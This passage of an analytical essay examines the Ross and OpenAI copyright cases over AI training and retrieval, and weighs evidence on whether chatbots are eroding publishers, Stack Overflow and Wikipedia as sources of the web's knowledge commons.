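Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service for searching court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross wanted to build a competing search engine, and its contractors used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with passages from decisions, graded by how well they answered it. The finished system matched lawyers' questions to passages from about ten million decisions.

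In 2025, the trial judge had found two kinds of market harm, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw and had also affected "a potential market for AI training data". Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought the judge gave the fourth factor too much weight but accepted that the finding of harm might be reasonable on those facts.

The appeals court upheld the judgment. In the opening pages of her opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) summed up the reasons, which were that Ross had aspired to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Her summary doesn't mention lost licence fees, and an appeals court can uphold a judgment without adopting every reason the trial judge gave. The ruling therefore supports Balaji more firmly on competition than on fees.

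The facts of the Ross case help Balaji's argument. Ross's search engine showed its customers passages from court decisions, which anyone may copy, and never had to show them a headnote, but Ross still lost. A company can therefore fail to establish fair use even when its product reproduces none of the protected writing it learned from, if the product competes closely enough with the original.

But ChatGPT is a much less obvious competitor than Ross. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. OpenAI built a general-purpose product, and programming questions are only some of the millions it answers. Ross's system also generated no new text, and the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. The headline of TechSpot's *A court just ruled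 that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) goes further than the ruling, which concerned one company's attempt to replace the product it had copied from.

Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. One view is in the title of Madigan's (2026) Copyright Alliance article, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Stein sits in a different circuit, so he doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit's decision.

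### The OpenAI cases before Judge Stein

Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Sag notes that Stein's ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims that training on their articles is not fair use. The publishers are challenging retrieval as well as training, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

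The Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a filing on 1 September 2026, telling Stein that training is fair use and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also warned that compulsory "paid licensing" would disadvantage American AI companies, according to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. That warning is an argument about industrial policy and doesn't show that publishers haven't lost readers. The filing surprised key government agencies (Fischer and Flynn, 2026, *Scoop*), and its position on dilution conflicts with the Copyright Office's.

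The department argues that judges should consider training separately from what the model later writes, and Sag mostly welcomes this approach in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. This is the department's most damaging point for Balaji, because he infers the purpose of the copying from the substitutes it produces. *Ross* weighs against separating the two, because the judges there took account of what the company was training its system to do.

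Of the 56 outside briefs Stein accepted, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither, according to the count Kang cites. At least 44 discuss market dilution, and more discuss the licensing market. Sag's brief formally supports neither side, although most of it favours OpenAI.

Stein had not ruled by 20 November 2026. He can grant summary judgment only if no important fact is in real dispute, so he could leave the question of market harm for a trial.

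## The warning about the web's knowledge commons

Balaji's essay is about copyright law, but he gave The New York Times a broader warning about the knowledge commons, the openly readable knowledge that people and organisations put on the web. "This is not a sustainable model for the internet ecosystem as a whole," he said.

Only that sentence is a direct quotation. The rest of the warning comes from the reporter's paraphrase, which eDiscovery Today reproduces. According to the paraphrase, Balaji thought chatbots were destroying the commercial viability of the individuals, businesses and internet services that produced the training data. Retelling the interview the next day, Meyer replaced "destroying" with "threaten". This is a much weaker claim because it only forecasts harm, whereas destruction ought to be visible in company accounts already. Neither version gives a timescale.

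OpenAI replied that training on public data was lawful and "fair to creators". It didn't address what would happen to sites that lost their readers.

### A loop with four links

The warning is easiest to test as a loop:

1. People read a chatbot's answer instead of visiting a site.
2. The site earns less, or fewer people take part in it.
3. People publish less new material on the open web.
4. Developers have less to train later models on, and chatbots have less to fetch.

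The second link works differently from site to site. Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, produces nearly 2 million articles a year. It mostly doesn't use paywalls and relies largely on advertising, licensing and sales commissions, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025). If someone asks ChatGPT which headphones to buy and never opens a Ziff Davis review, the publisher loses both the advertising revenue and the commission.

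A newspaper that sells subscriptions has more protection because its regular readers have already paid. When an occasional reader goes to a chatbot instead, the newspaper loses a little advertising revenue and perhaps a future subscriber.

Sites that run on volunteers lose contributors. Many people who answer strangers' questions do it partly for recognition. Kenny Ching found that respected contributors were withdrawing from Stack Overflow, and he attributes this to what he calls "signal compression". When a chatbot's answer looks as good as an expert's, the expert gets less credit for writing one and may stop answering (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*). Ching measured the withdrawal, but the motive is his interpretation.

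On a forum, the second and third links are almost the same, since a question nobody posts is also a page nobody publishes. That makes Stack Overflow, where new questions are down by more than 99%, the best-measured case. The effect on journalism is harder to measure, because a newspaper can lose readers for years before it cuts a reporter's job, and US newspapers were shrinking long before ChatGPT. Nobody has yet shown how much journalism has gone unpublished because of chatbots.

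### What OpenAI and Microsoft staff wrote

On 17 September 2026, a less redacted version of the news publishers' request for summary judgment became public. It quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote in June 2023 of the "existential threat" that publishers faced from AI products (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). In February 2024 he added that the products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved (Parekh, 2026, *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war*). An OpenAI engineer predicted in February 2023 that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

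Someone at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and co-defendant, wrote that the company's content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its models and the web. The writer thought it highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers" (The A.V. Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots give people the information on the spot, "versus needing to go to the underlying source" (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*).

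The statements carry some weight because these people knew the products well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. But the publishers' lawyers chose the passages, often only a few words long, from a much larger set of documents. Turley and the Microsoft writer were also giving opinions and forecasts, and neither passage measures how many readers any publisher has lost.

Microsoft has distanced itself from the harshest language, in which Brent Hecht, its director of applied science, called large models "a product that destroys its supply chain". A spokesperson said his comments "reflect one employee's individual perspective" and not the company's views (The Corvallis Advocate's *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026)). Microsoft told the court that Hecht, who also works at Northwestern University, was not a decision maker and that it employed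 him to offer divergent views, as Parekh notes. That is a fair reason not to treat his memos as company policy, but it doesn't show that his reasoning was wrong.

OpenAI gives its factual response in its own request for summary judgment, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed 13 days before the unsealing. The economist Avi Goldfarb, whom OpenAI hired as an expert, used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and he found no effect. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts criticised his analysis without producing one of their own.

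Goldfarb's approach is the right kind of test for the first link, and it addresses the question much more directly than an executive's memo does. The public version of the brief gives few details, so outsiders can't judge how small an effect he could have detected. People who started using ChatGPT may also have already been reading more and more news, which could hide a loss caused by ChatGPT. And a finding about news sites may not apply to a programming forum, where an answer more often ends the reader's interest in the subject.

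The companies' accounts don't show destruction either. According to OpenAI, the Times has record subscriber numbers and passed its goal of 12 million in 2025. Ziff Davis is a harder test because it depends more on passing visitors, but its revenue still grew by 3.5% that year. However, it bought the technology site CNET in 2024, and including a full year of CNET's sales would raise the growth figure. Both companies might have grown faster without chatbots, but their growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that their businesses were already collapsing.

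### Clicks on Bing and Copilot

The publishers' brief includes Microsoft's comparison of click-through rates, the share of displayed links that people click, on its Bing search engine and its Copilot chatbot. The rates for the websites of the Times and the Daily News group were 83–93% lower on Copilot, according to Davies and Guaglione. The A.V. Club describes the same figure as a fall on Bing over time, but the account comparing the two products is more specific.

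If people clicked a Times link 10 times out of every 100 on Bing, they would click it once or twice out of 100 on Copilot. That strongly supports the engineer's prediction about links. It doesn't mean that the Times lost 83–93% of its visitors, because the loss also depends on how many searches moved from Bing to Copilot. If 5% of Bing searches moved and their click-through rate fell by 90%, the Times would lose 4.5% of its clicks from Bing. People may also ask a chatbot different questions from those they type into a search box, including many that would never have led to a newspaper.

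The comparison also concerns retrieval, while Balaji's copyright argument is about training, so the Copilot figures can't directly support his argument. They are relevant to his warning to the Times, which was about chatbots in general.

For news, retrieval is probably the larger threat, because a model can't learn this morning's events from an archive. OpenAI points out that more than 95% of the Times articles in the lawsuit appeared before the company existed, and two-thirds before 1981. It argues that reading ChatGPT's version of those old facts can't reduce demand for today's reporting. The argument is convincing for breaking news, but less so for recipes, reviews and background articles that people still read years later. Stack Overflow's early losses, by contrast, came while ChatGPT answered mostly from training. An explanation of floating point from 2012 is still correct, so a model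 that has learned it once can replace visits indefinitely.

Publishers have some control over retrieval. OpenAI publishes the name of its page-fetching software and instructions for blocking it, and complains that the Times waited nearly a year to block it. Blocking protects an article but may not bring back its readers. If another outlet has reported the same facts and allows the software, the chatbot can still answer the question, and the publisher that blocked it loses even the few clicks a link would have brought.

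### Wikipedia's middle position

On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, asked Judge Stein to accept a brief that drew a similar line between training and retrieval. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). The Foundation formally supports neither side. Rijo notes that OpenAI left this brief out when it published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs the next day.

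The brief is advocacy and adds no new data, but it is still informative because Wikipedia is one of the most useful sources of training data and the people who run it don't want judges to forbid the training. They worry that retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". Their position also reflects Wikipedia's circumstances, since its articles already carry an open licence like the one on Stack Overflow's posts. The Foundation has no subscriptions to protect, and it builds machine-learning tools itself. A newspaper could accept every point about retrieval and still object to unpaid training.

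A rule requiring chatbots to attribute the material they retrieve might bring Wikipedia more credit than visitors. Readers would learn who wrote the material, which matters to volunteers, but most would probably stay in the chatbot. Copilot's click-through rates show that very few people click links when a chatbot provides them.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024, a figure it reached after improving its detection of bots that pass for people. The Foundation blamed generative AI and social media, and singled out search engines that answer questions on the results page, often using Wikipedia's own material. It measured the decline but had no comparison group that could separate these causes.

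Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing 8% of its readers doesn't reduce its ad revenue. The Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer visitors means fewer people who might start editing or donate. That is plausible, but a small fall in readership needn't reduce the number of committed editors by the same proportion.

Training also costs Wikipedia money, regardless of substitution. Developers use automated programs called crawlers to collect its pages, and the Foundation pays for the computers that respond. AI-training bots account for nearly a third of its most expensive traffic, according to *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), from the copyright-law blog Copyhype. Copyhype argues that if courts count the public benefits of AI, they should also count the damage to the sources it draws on. This is close to a legal version of Balaji's warning, and it would require judges to consider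 people who aren't parties to the case.

### Licence income and the contributors

AI companies could break the loop at the second link by paying their data sources. In a 2024 stock-market filing, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at a total of $203 million over two to three years. The Wikimedia Foundation sells AI companies faster and more reliable access to data that is free to reuse. Its customers include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (*Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*), but the prices of those deals are undisclosed.

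Stack Overflow announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, also without disclosing prices. These deals let the company earn money from its archive after most people have stopped asking questions there. Balaji's warning was too broad in this respect, because a business can remain viable while losing the community that made it valuable.

The contributors receive none of this money. When Stack Overflow announced its OpenAI deal, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, and moderators suspended accounts. Paying volunteers might not bring them back, since few wrote for money. Paying the company doesn't restore the recognition volunteers used to get from other programmers or give them new questions to answer.

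A forum's archive will also become dated if hardly anyone adds to it. An AI developer may pay well for 15 years of answers but has less reason to renew the licence if there are few new ones. A newspaper, however, can spend its licence fee on reporters and produce more of what the developer wants to buy. Licensing can therefore restore funding for new work at professional publishers, if the fees are large enough, but it does much less for forums. Small sites that no AI company would bother to pay get nothing from it.

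### What readers gain, and whether it lasts

The publishers quote Microsoft's lead lawyer as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving a list of links (MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026)). They use the remark as evidence of substitution, but it also describes well why people like chatbots. A programmer who wonders why 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal exactly 0.3 in code gets an explanation in seconds and can ask a follow-up question without a moderator closing it. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. A full account of the harm to websites has to weigh that harm against these benefits.

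If the loop stopped at the second link, society might well benefit overall, with some site owners poorer but a great many readers better off. Balaji's warning is strongest if the fourth link also holds, because the answers today's readers enjoy would then leave future readers worse off.

So far the fourth link looks weak in programming, the field where the first three are best documented. AI models became much better at programming while Stack Overflow emptied. They could still learn from the site's old answers and from public code and software manuals. Developers can also train a model on the programs it writes that pass tests, which doesn't require a forum. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise cautions that fewer public contributions won't necessarily make future models less capable.

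The commons could shrink without the models getting worse. Programmers who once posted a problem in public now describe it to a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from the conversation. Other discussions have moved to private workplace channels. The knowledge still exists, but a student can't find it with a search engine, and a new AI company can't train on it. The move from public forums to chatbots would give an advantage to the firms that already have the most users.

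A shortage would be hardest to avoid in news. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't work out from old articles what a city council decided last night. Someone has to attend the meeting or obtain the minutes, and a chatbot can fetch the report only if somebody has published one. The "doom loop" is a reasonable forecast for news, but it still depends on losses that Goldfarb didn't find at the publishers he studied, and on newsrooms responding to those losses by cutting their reporting.

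A real shortage might also partly correct itself. If chatbots began to fail on new software or local events, people would have a reason to return to forums and newspapers, and AI companies to pay more for fresh material. This would come too late for a newspaper that had already closed. A forum would also be slow to recover, because its answers depend on experts who still visit regularly.
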